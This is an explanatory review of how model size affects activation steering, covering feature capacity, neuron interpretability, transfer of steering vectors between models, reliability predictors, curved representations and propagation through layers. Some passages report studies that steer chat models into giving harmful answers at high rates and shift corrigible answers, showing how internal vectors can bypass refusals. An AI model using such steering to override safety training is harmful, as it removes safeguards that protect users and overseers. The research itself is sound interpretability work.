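Their theory uses a simple network that learns several tasks at once, each requiring its own set of features. A feature's utility is its task's frequency times its contribution to that task. They prove that the best network of width N keeps exactly the N features with the highest utility.

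Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and the features of each contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05, and the fifth feature of the common task has 0.04. A network of width 4 therefore keeps none of the rare task's features, however long it trains, but a network of width 5 keeps the first one.

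The researchers also explain how the smaller network loses the rare task during training. It learns a little from each rare example, but it still has much to learn about the common tasks, and updates from those tasks overwrite its progress before the next rare example arrives. A wide network soon learns the common tasks almost fully, so their updates become weak and progress on the rare task can accumulate. To test this, the researchers kept a rare task's overall frequency constant but presented its examples in larger, less frequent batches. The longer gaps hurt narrow networks much more than wide ones.

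Huang and colleagues also use the word "interference", but they mean a conflict between weight updates during training. In steering, the word refers to something that happens while the finished model runs. A model could have had a lot of interference during training and still have fairly clean directions for the features it learned.

The researchers then trained language models of the OLMo design, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks. One was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock). Each task had 10,000 examples, half held back for testing. Task examples appeared at rates ranging from about a thousand per training batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks well enough to solve new examples.

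This experiment comes unusually close to isolating the effect of width. The smallest model had 8 layers and all the others had 16, so from 20 million to 4 billion parameters the researchers increased the width, the size of the feed-forward parts and the number of attention heads without changing the depth. In models that had learned the comparison task, the researchers also found that a single direction in the first layer's residual stream encoded the order of the symbols. This feature appeared sooner and more clearly in the larger models.

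They also measured the conflict during training, by comparing the directions in which the comparison task and ordinary text pull the weights. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model, which they attributed mostly to random collisions. In the 1-billion-parameter model it was about 0.0001 ± 0.02, effectively zero.

The finding matters most for steering toward rare targets. Training data contains plenty of polite, flattering and cautious text, and developers train assistants directly on refusals, so a 7-billion-parameter model very likely has features for all of these. It may not have features for a specialised legal doctrine or a minor historical figure. Huang and colleagues point out that adding more examples of a task to the training data might be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model, so a small model with the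 right data could have a direction that a larger one lacks. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for much longer than usual.

The two toy models also differ in what extra width does. Huang and colleagues assume a network whose N stored directions are exactly perpendicular. This resembles weak superposition, where extra width adds features. Liu and colleagues think real language models are in strong superposition, where all the features are already present and extra width reduces their overlap. The OLMo results show that real models do gain features as they widen, at least for rare tasks at small sizes, and the output matrices show that token directions separate. Both could be happening in the same model, with common features overlapping less while rare ones appear for the first time.

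### Do neurons in larger models have one job each?

A third line of evidence comes from individual neurons. The feed-forward part of each layer computes many intermediate numbers, called neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to its value. If a neuron represents a single concept, its direction could serve as a steering vector. For years, most researchers thought neurons were a poor place to look for such directions, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

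In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's values) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and says that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise.

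According to Cammarata, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture to someone who sees only the first and last patterns. In an older image model, a well-known neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars turns out to respond to V-shapes in general.

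GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model, offers a rough comparison. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026). In 2023, at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. The sampling error for 500 neurons is about 4 percentage points, too small to explain the gap between 70% and 90%. But the two models come from different developers and are years apart, and one figure counts neurons while the other counts poles, so the comparison doesn't establish that size made the difference.

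Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is important, makes a similar point about the larger jump, from 1.7% to 90%. Those figures come from different models and different tools, so most of the jump may reflect better methods of interpretation. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). He also worries that researchers who understand part of what a neuron does could still miss something it does in combination with other neurons. Cammarata calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary, and had not yet published the technical paper behind it when the essay appeared.

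Nanda's objection about definitions matters a lot for steering. A neuron that has grown from representing "iy" to representing "do it yourself" may count as having one function, but an experimenter who steers along its direction should expect to strengthen both. If the experimenter wanted only one of them, the other is a side effect, even if we can explain how the neuron came to represent both.

Some independent evidence supports using neurons as units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's computation takes about as few feed-forward neurons as sparse autoencoder directions. This makes it more plausible that a few neurons could control a behaviour, but it isn't evidence about model size.

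Even if each neuron had exactly one function, neurons would still interfere with each other in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and a width of 1,600, or 192 neurons per dimension, so the neurons' output directions cannot all be perpendicular. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition in neurons, but the interference in the residual stream follows from there being more neurons than dimensions.

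### From available directions to a change in behaviour

A wider model has room for more directions, but it may not use them. The 28,000 directions that fit into a width of 4,096 would also fit in an untrained model, which has no behaviours to steer. In a trained model, even a direction that clearly separates refusals from other answers may only encode a fact about the text that later layers don't use. Huang and colleagues dealt with this in their artificial tasks by looking for directions that changed the model's answer when altered. Most evidence about clean features, however, only shows that they can be read from a model's activations, so whether cleaner directions also steer better needs to be tested separately.

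A shortage of directions probably doesn't limit steering in small models. Steering towards one behaviour takes one direction, so even a study of 67 behaviours, like the one by Ong and colleagues, needs only 67, and a width of 4,096 has ample space for them. Width could still help by reducing overlap between directions or making room for rare features, but the number of available directions hardly matters for refusal or sycophancy.

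Width does make a large difference to how a model responds to random disturbances, and it is easy to mistake this for resistance to steering. Let f be the unit vector that a later layer reads, so that the amount of the feature in an activation h is f · h. We add a disturbance of length L, first aimed along f and then along a random unit vector u:

aimed: f · (h + Lf) = f · h + L

random: f · (h + Lu) = f · h + L(f · u), where f · u is about ±1/√d

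The aimed disturbance changes the feature by L at any width. With L = 10, the random one changes it by about 0.16 at a width of 4,096 and 0.11 at 8,192, so the aimed disturbance is 64 times as effective in the narrower model and about 90 times in the wider one. A wide model can therefore respond very little to random noise and still respond fully to a vector that points in the feature's direction.

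A steering vector doesn't have to be aimed perfectly. One of length 10 whose overlap with f is only 0.3 still changes the feature by 3, far more than a random vector would. The rest of the vector has a length of about 9.5. If it isn't aligned with any particular feature, it shifts each one by about 0.15 or less, but there are many thousands of features, so the combined effect on the model may still be noticeable.

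The effect of a random disturbance shrinks with width only if the disturbance has the same total length in both models. If the noise adds a typical amount s to every entry of an activation of width d, its length is s√d. This growth in length cancels the shrinkage, so the noise changes the feature by about s at any width. In either case, an aimed disturbance changes the feature √d times as much as a random one of the same length.

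Many studies compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length, as Raj did in one control. In a wider model, the random vectors should affect the target feature less, so the steering vector will look better by comparison even if its own effect hasn't changed. Raj's other control, which matches the random vectors by disruption instead of length, largely avoids this problem.

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how many of the following tokens an attacker could dictate exactly by changing activations freely in every dimension. That number grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations Fort altered, and the number dictated per altered token grew roughly in proportion to the model's width. Across models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, dictating each output token required control of 16 to 25 dimensions.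 At a width of 2,000, control of a single token's activation would therefore be enough to dictate about 80 to 125 tokens.

The extra control that Fort found in wider models came from altering more dimensions at once. Control per dimension stayed about the same, and altering only a fraction of the dimensions reduced the effect in proportion. A steering vector gives the experimenter one direction and one adjustable number, α, which amounts to 1/d of the dimensions. If this relation holds down to that fraction, the width cancels out, and one direction would control between 1/25 and 1/16 of an exactly chosen token at any width. Ordinary steering is an easier task, because it only needs to make a kind of answer more likely and doesn't have to dictate the words. But it still uses a single direction, so Fort's result doesn't show that wider models are easier to steer this way.

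## Do clearer internal directions make steering work better?

The argument that larger models are easier to steer depends on both their internal directions becoming clearer with size and clearer directions making steering work better.

### Do concepts become easier to separate in larger models?

Marks and Tegmark made an early version of the first claim in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They argued that large enough language models represent the truth of simple factual statements linearly, so a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones. Similarly, in the OLMo experiments on rare tasks, the direction for the order of the symbols appeared sooner and more clearly in the larger models.

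Both results concern information a small model may lack. A model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones has little to represent, so a clearer truth direction may just reflect more knowledge. Small models can already refuse and flatter, so the directions for these behaviours won't necessarily become clearer in the same way as models grow.

Separability is also easy to overestimate in wide models. A linear classifier trained on 500 positive and 500 negative activations from Llama 2 7B has 4,096 weights and only 1,000 examples to fit, so it can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. In the 70B model, it could do the same with about 8,000 examples. A comparison between sizes therefore needs to test the classifier on examples it wasn't trained on, because perfectly separating the training examples gets easier with width even if the concept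 is no better represented.

### Can a vector from a small model steer a large one?

If a simple map turns a small model's directions into a large model's, the two models probably organise these concepts in much the same way. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested this with a matrix T. (This is a different group from the one that ran the OLMo experiments.) They ran the same texts through a source model and a target model, then used least squares to find the T that best predicts the target's activations from the source's:

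h(target) ≈ h(source) T

Multiplying the source model's steering vector by T gives a vector of the right width for the target model. The experiments covered eleven concepts in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of each model's answers that were harmful. The ranges cover the two possible source models.

| Target model | No steering | Its own vector | Transferred vector, T fitted on harmfulness | Transferred vector, T fitted on another concept |
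|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 96% | 96% | 36–94% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 88% | 88–90% | 32–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 100% | 96–98% | 38–64% |

Transferred vectors work almost exactly as well as the target's own when T comes from texts about the same concept. However, the method makes this result likely in advance. Since multiplying by T preserves averages and differences, a CAA vector becomes:

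v(source) T = average of (h⁺ − h⁻) T ≈ average of the target's own differences = v(target)

If T fits the example pairs well, the transferred vector is close to the one we would get by running CAA on the target. With a few hundred pairs and several thousand dimensions, the fit can be exact. The harmfulness vectors come from a related method that takes the main direction among the differences instead of their average, but much the same reasoning applies.

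The last column is the better test because T was not fitted on the concept it transfers. Steering still worked, but usually much less well. For corrigibility in Llama 2, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 64% without steering and 91% with the model's own vector. With vectors transferred by an unrelated T, it was 74% from Qwen2 and 84% from Llama 3.1. With a random T, it fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The models seem to share some structure across concepts, but a single matrix captures only part of it.

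Those three models are almost the same size. To test transfer from small to large, Huang and colleagues took a harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B and mapped it into Qwen2 7B, which then gave harmful answers 86% or 88% of the time (the text and the figure differ). In the 0.5B model, the same vector had produced harmful answers at most 54% of the time. But the researchers again fitted T on harmfulness texts that they had run through the 7B model, and the result matches the 88% that the 7B model reached with its own vector. The mapping may therefore have largely reconstructed that vector, so the test doesn't establish that a weak model can supply a strong steering vector.

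The gap between 54% and 88% may be evidence that the larger model is easier to steer, but it could also arise because the 0.5B model often writes text too poor for a classifier to count as harmful.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) also mapped steering vectors from small models to large ones, using a matrix plus a constant shift. They report strong evidence that the vectors can keep their effect. They propose that this works because models trained on the same data build their representations from a common set of features, whatever their size.

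Successful transfer of directions from a small model to a large one makes it less likely that large models organise common concepts in a fundamentally tidier way, because the small model already had corresponding directions. Transfer provides little evidence about rare concepts, since a linear map can't cover more dimensions of the large model than the small model has, and it can't supply a feature that the small model never learned.

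### Do tidier examples predict better steering?

The second claim has had more direct tests, though most compare behaviours within one model. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat using 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour or attitude. They made each vector from 250 examples, added it at layer 13 with α = 1, and tested it on 500 new questions. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour, subtracted its score for the other answer, and measured how much steering changed this difference.

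The average change was in the intended direction, but about a third of the individual answers moved the wrong way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets, and at 50% the vector moved answers the wrong way as often as the right way. In a related master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared seven ways of writing the training prompts and found that the overall share of wrong-way changes varied from 29% to 43%. A wrong-way change can be small and may not alter the chosen answer.

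Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would do well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. The earlier example had differences of (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 4) and a steering vector of (1, 2, 2). Their cosine similarities with the vector are 0.75 and 0.95, so the directional agreement is 0.85.

For real behaviours, the individual differences agree much less in direction. Braun divided their average length by the length of the steering vector. If the differences all have the same length, this ratio is 1/c, where c is their average cosine with the steering vector, because the parts that disagree cancel out in the average. The ratio was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable, which corresponds to cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Even in the most steerable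 datasets, a typical difference is therefore about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

The other predictor is separation along the steering vector. The researchers projected every activation onto the line between the positive and negative averages and computed

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical spread within each group)

If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ is 1, and a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify about 31% of normally distributed examples.

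Datasets with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. The link with effect size may partly reflect steering strength. When the differences point in less consistent directions, their average is shorter, so a fixed α of 1 steers those behaviours more weakly. The link with wrong-way answers is more convincing, because weak steering in the right direction should still move most answers the right way.

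Another of Braun's results suggests that agreement between the differences may not be what makes steering work. Adding an instruction to the training prompts to show or avoid the behaviour made the differences agree much more closely, yet no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others. The differences probably agreed more because every pair now contained a similar instruction, and the behaviour was no easier to change. Vectors from different types of prompt had cosines as low as 0.07, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour than on how closely the differences agree.

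### Does the study of 50 behaviours contradict this?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relation between how well the positive and negative examples separated and how well steering worked. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to narcissism. For each behaviour, they combined five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions to make 200 examples. They then steered the model by adding the average difference between the positive and negative examples' activations at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

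The correlation between separation and the average score was −0.045 (p = 0.756). With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so the data rule out a strong positive relation but not a weak one.

This looks like a direct contradiction, but the two groups measured different things.

| | Braun and colleagues | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B |
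| Separation | Distance between the averages, divided by the spread | Difference between the averages, with no correction for spread |
| Outcome | Change in preference between two fixed answers | Level of the behaviour in free text |
| Strength | α = 1 for the main tests | α from 1 to 20 |

Bas and Novak describe their separation measure in one passage as the difference between the positive and negative activations, and in another as the difference between the behaviour scores of the positive and negative training examples. Neither of these is d′. Under the first description, two behaviours whose average positive and negative activations are 2 apart have the same separation, even if one has a d′ of 4 and the other a d′ of 1.

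The studies also measure outcomes differently. Bas and Novak correlated separation with the final score and did not subtract the unsteered score, so a behaviour the model already shows can score well even if steering adds little.

It can therefore be true both that a long difference vector predicts little and that a consistent one predicts fewer failures. One of Bas and Novak's experiments supports this reading. As they added training examples, the average difference got shorter but steering improved, presumably because averaging removed noise. It is not known whether d′ would predict success in free text.

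Each study also steered only one model, so its results compare behaviours within that model. The same relation might not hold between models of different sizes. To test the second claim, researchers would have to measure d′ and steerability for the same behaviours across a model family and see whether they rise together.

### Reading a concept and causing a behaviour

A direction can reveal a concept without controlling the behaviour that goes with it. Suppose positive activations are (1, 1), negative ones are (−1, −1), and later layers use only the first entry to choose the answer. The direction (0, 1) separates the two groups perfectly. Adding 2 × (0, 1) to a negative activation gives (−1, 1). A probe on the second entry now classifies it as positive, but the answer doesn't change because the first entry is still −1.

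As in the earlier calculation with aimed and random disturbances, a push changes the answer only to the extent that it lies along the direction that later layers use, and separation gives no information about that direction. A CAA vector works better than (0, 1) in this example because it is the full difference, (2, 2), which includes the entry that later layers use. But half of its squared length is in the other entry, and in a real model that part could disturb something else.

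Braun's thesis shows that a readable direction can be misleading. For a poorly steerable dataset, the positive and negative activations overlapped heavily along the CAA vector, yet trained classifiers found directions that separated them almost completely. Some of this separation is the overfitting described above, since Braun trained and tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations. The steering vector also moved the negative activations onto the positive ones along the classifiers' directions, but this happens by construction, because adding the difference between two averages moves one average onto the other along every direction. Steering will therefore tend to look successful when measured with a probe, whether or not the model's answers changed.

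Llama 3.1 8B represents the seven weekdays as points arranged roughly in a circle, in calendar order. Earlier researchers had noticed that mentioning a time of day shifts a weekday's activation slightly towards the day before or after, and suggested that positions between two days might represent the time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) confirmed the shift but found that it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size.

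They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the weekday's activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same length along a direction outside the circle that separates "early" from "late" moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The position on the circle therefore carries some information about the time, but the model hardly uses it to predict the hour.

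### When the representation is curved

The weekday circle also poses a problem for the steering equation, which moves an activation in a straight line. On a perfect circle with a radius of 1, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre and at least 0.8 from each of the seven days. Steering to that midpoint gives later layers an activation unlike any that the model normally produces. Shorter moves are safer because they stay closer to the circle. The midpoint between Monday and Tuesday, for example, is 0.90 from the centre.

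In Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, researchers propose following the curve instead. (A manifold is a curve or curved surface within a larger space.) Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, give the full method. They ask Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", average the layer-28 activations for each answer, reduce them to 64 dimensions, and fit a smooth curve s through the averages. Each point on the curve has a coordinate u, much like a distance along a road. The two ways of moving from a start h₀ to an end h₁, as t goes from 0 to 1, are

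straight: h(t) = (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

along the curve: h(t) = s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

The second method replaces the activation with a point on the curve, so it needs a fitted curve as well as a start and an end. When the researchers followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. The straight path made the probability jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day.

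They measured the difference by recording how far steering moved the model's output probabilities from their unsteered values and adding this up over each path. A lower total is better.

| Concept | Straight path | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The average improvement was a factor of 2.8. The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. For weekdays, the path they found matched the fitted curve better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 versus 0.42), even though the search did not use the curve.

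Both methods start and end at the same points, so the gain is in the outputs between those points. This would matter more to someone who wants a moderate amount of a behaviour than to someone who only wants to reach the end. The method relies on knowing the order of the values in advance, and the experiments measured only the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test refusal or sycophancy, and it isn't clear what the curve for either would look like.

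Gupta and colleagues doubt that the curve between the weekdays represents anything. After they removed the shift caused by surrounding words, activations from ordinary web text formed seven clusters with little between them. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, its activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days, so it did not fill the gap between them. When the researchers steered along the curve at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the outputs barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The smooth transitions seem to depend on steering close to the output. Weekdays are separate categories, though, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

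Neither group tested whether curvature grows with model size. Wurgaft and colleagues ran their main language experiments on one 8-billion-parameter model, and Gupta and colleagues used three models from different families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. If representations became more curved in larger models, steering in a straight line at the same relative strength would move activations out of their normal region sooner, which could offset some of the benefit of clearer directions.

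The layer-2 experiment gives more direct evidence about depth. The contrast between slow changes near each day and fast changes between days became stronger at each later stage of the network. Later layers seem to pull an activation back towards the nearest day after a small push but let it switch to another day after a large enough one.

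## What happens to an added vector as it passes through more layers?

In Llama 2 7B, a vector added at the best steering layer passes through 19 more layers before the output. At the same relative position in the 70B model, it would pass through 47 or 48. Each layer can leave the vector unchanged, strengthen it, turn part of it into something else or cancel it, so extra depth could help or hurt steering.

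### Following one vector to the output

Let F_l(h) be what layer l adds to the residual stream. If the experimenter adds αv just before layer k, the final stream changes by

αv + Σ [F_l(steered) − F_l(unsteered)]

where the sum runs over layer k and every later layer. This follows from the way Taimeskhanov and colleagues write out the steered stream of a real transformer. The vector αv itself always reaches the end intact, however deep the model is, and a layer can counteract it only by writing something that points the other way. Depth matters because a deeper model has more terms in the sum.

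For a small push, each layer's reaction is roughly proportional to the change in its input. A matrix J_l, the layer's Jacobian, describes this reaction: each entry gives the change in one number of the layer's output for a unit change in one number of its input. A change δ that enters the layer therefore leaves it as δ + J_l·δ, or (I + J_l)·δ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Chaining the layers gives

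change in output ≈ W · (I + J_L) ··· (I + J_k) · αv

Here L is the last layer, and W combines the final normalisation with the output matrix, so the result is a change in each token's score. The bracket nearest to v acts first.

In each bracket, I is the residual connection, which carries the change forward, and J is the layer's own contribution. If J·v is zero, the vector passes through the layer unchanged. If J·v is 0.1v, the layer strengthens the vector by a tenth, and if it is −0.1v, the layer cancels a tenth of it. J·v can also point in a new direction u. For instance, adding a refusal vector might make a layer add the direction for apologetic words. The original vector is still present, but after many layers the total change may point in quite a different direction from v.

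Small changes to the vector compound across layers. If every layer strengthens it by 10%, it grows to 6.1 times its original size after 19 layers and 97 times after 48. If every layer instead cancels 10% of it, about 13% remains after 19 layers and 0.6% after 48. A small effect per layer could therefore make a deep model far more sensitive to steering than a shallow one, or almost insensitive to it, depending on whether the layers strengthen or cancel the vector. This assumes that each layer changes the vector as much in a deep model as in a shallow one, which may well be false.

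Disturbances grow as they pass through the layers of real models. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), a study of models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, compared two kinds of disturbance that started at the same length. Disturbances that changed the activation's direction grew by a factor of 24.8 by the last layer, while those that changed only its length grew by a factor of 7.8, partly because normalisation absorbs changes in length. The residual stream also gets longer from layer to layer, so both kinds grew less relative to it.

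The change can also end up far from the direction that an experimenter would choose at a later layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors for reasoning and found that steering at different layers worked about equally well. But the shift that an early vector caused at later layers was nearly perpendicular to those layers' own steering vectors, so there seem to be several ways to produce the same behaviour. Measuring how much of v survives would therefore miss part of its effect.

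### How attention spreads the vector to later tokens

In the formula, h can stand for the activations of all the tokens stacked together. J then includes the effect of each token on later tokens through attention.

An attention head gives each token it can read a weight aⱼ. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the tokens' activations xⱼ, multiplied by a matrix M. If we ignore normalisation and add the same vector s to every token, the output becomes

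Σ aⱼ M(xⱼ + s) = Σ aⱼ M xⱼ + M s

The head therefore adds the same extra M·s to its output whichever tokens it attends to. If only token j carries the vector, the head adds aⱼ·M·s, which is a tenth as much when the token's attention weight aⱼ is 0.1. This is one reason why adding a vector throughout the answer has a much stronger effect than adding it once.

Steering could also change which tokens the attention heads attend to. A head sets its weights by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each token it can read. In a simplified head that ignores word order, adding the same vector to every token can change the weights only through the query, because the change to the keys shifts every score by the same amount. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) tested this effect for refusal in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Freezing the attention weights at every layer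 reduced steering performance by only 8.83%, much less than disabling the other components tested. Attention seems to affect steering mainly through the content it moves between tokens.

Steering also affects later output through the generated text. Once the vector has changed a word, that word becomes part of the model's input for everything that follows, even if the experimenter then removes the vector. Experiments often keep the vector in place anyway. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) added emotion vectors at three layers, to every token and at every step of generation.

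A vector added at a later layer spreads less to other tokens. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely affected them, apart from some layers at the very top. If steering works the same way, a vector added at a late layer to only the prompt tokens would have little effect on the answer, so the experimenter would have to add it to each new token.

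This is clearer in models that process images. *Line of Sight* (2025) added steering vectors to the tokens that represent an image and found that the vectors had less effect at deeper layers. After layer 12, even erasing the image tokens barely changed the coherence of the model's text, presumably because the model had already moved the information it needed elsewhere. Steering was weak there because later layers were no longer using the tokens that carried the vector, not because the vector had faded.

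### Does a longer stream dilute the vector?

The residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it. In GPT-2 XL, it grows by about 4.5% per layer over most of the network. If later layers only carry the vector along, its length stays the same while the stream's length is multiplied by

1.045¹⁹ ≈ 2.3 over 19 layers, and 1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3 over 48 layers

A vector that starts at a relative strength of 0.2 would end at 0.087 in the shallower model, turning the final stream by about 5 degrees, and at 0.024 in the deeper one, turning it by about 1.4 degrees. On this account, the vector ends up weaker relative to the stream in larger models.

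This calculation is rough because it uses one growth rate for both models, and the stream may grow less per layer in a deeper model. If it grew by only 1.8% per layer there, it would lengthen 2.3 times in total, the same as in the shallower model, and the extra layers would cause no extra dilution. In some open models, the stream even gets shorter over part of the network.

Dilution affects everything the model itself adds at the same layer as the steering vector, and at the same rate. When an unsteered model detects a harmful request halfway through the network, that signal is also diluted before it reaches the output, yet the model still refuses. Training has presumably tuned the later layers to respond to such signals at the size they normally arrive. A steering vector about as long as the natural difference between positive and negative examples should therefore survive about as well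 as the natural signal does.

Later layers could also write the concept again, which would offset the growth of the residual stream. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one, while leaving in place whatever the layers in between had written. If those layers had made their own lasting version of the concept, the effect should have survived. In all fourteen cases, seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, the effect disappeared unless the vector was subtracted late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when the subtraction came at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. So the behaviour depended on the original vector still being present through most of the network. The tasks were all about words, so a behaviour such as refusal might be different.

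### Pushing harder, or at several layers

An experimenter can compensate for dilution with a larger α, but the next few layers can then receive an activation unlike those they normally process. For the vector to end at a relative strength of 0.087 in the deeper model as well, it would have to start at 0.72 instead of 0.2, which would turn the stream by 36 degrees at the steering layer instead of 11.

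Adding two smaller vectors avoids this. Suppose the experimenter adds one at the original layer and another 24 layers later, each at a relative strength of 0.19. If the vectors point the same way and the layers only carry them forward, the final strength is again about 0.087, but neither addition turns the stream by more than about 11 degrees. A single vector added closer to the output would also be diluted less, but fewer layers would be left to act on the concept.

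Vectors added at different layers can interfere with each other, however. A CAA vector from layer 30 is the average difference between examples at that layer, which already includes the difference from layer 20 as transformed by the layers in between. Adding both vectors at full strength may therefore count the same signal twice. *Where to Steer* (2026) cites such interactions as one reason for using a single layer, along with less computation and fewer settings to choose.

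*TopoSteer* (2026) describes a sequential method that accounts for interactions between vectors added at different layers. The usual method chooses all the layers from measurements on the unsteered model, but those measurements may no longer describe the model once the first vector is added. The sequential method adds one vector, runs the examples through the steered model, and recomputes the vectors and layer scores before choosing the next layer. Steering at five layers therefore takes five rounds of measurement instead of one. A comparison of model sizes that steers at only one layer may underrate how steerable the deeper model is, if that model needs steering spread across several layers.

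### Do later layers absorb small pushes?

The first-order formula treats each J as fixed, but a layer's response to an added vector depends on the activation it receives. A small vector that has almost no effect on a model could have a large effect if it were only slightly larger.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found this pattern by moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. They recorded the activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer, at the last token. They then ran the first prompt with its activation replaced by

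A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final activation moved. When the prompts were dissimilar, the output hardly changed near either end and jumped in between. When they were similar, such as two sentences that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", it changed at a fairly steady rate. The researchers call the flat parts stable regions.

A further test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from two families, OLMo and Qwen2. The jump was steeper in larger models. It also got steeper during training, and untrained models showed almost no jump.

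As an invented example of how a steeper jump would affect steering, suppose the output follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−s(t − 0.5))), with s = 8 in a small model and s = 20 in a large one.

| Distance moved towards B | Change in the small model's output | Change in the large model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 83% | 98% |

The large model looks harder to steer in the first row and easier in the last, although only the strength of the added vector differs between the rows.

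It isn't clear that depth causes the steeper jumps. OLMo 7B has twice as many layers as OLMo 1B, but it is also twice as wide. Qwen2 1.5B and 7B both have 28 layers, so depth can't explain any difference between them. Steering also differs from this experiment in two important ways. Experimenters usually add a steering vector in the middle of the network, and in Qwen2 1.5B the jump was gentler when Janiak and colleagues intervened after layer 7. A steering vector also doesn't usually lead straight to another prompt's activation. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

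*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* makes a more direct case that depth matters. This 2026 study rotated activations at an early layer without changing their length, and measured the response at the second-to-last layer. It used layers far apart because earlier work had found that the flat parts become more pronounced with more layers between the disturbance and the measurement. That fits the weekday experiments, in which steering at layer 2 gave sharper switches between days than steering at layer 28. The resistance also depends on direction, so a model that resists random disturbances may still respond to a steering vector.

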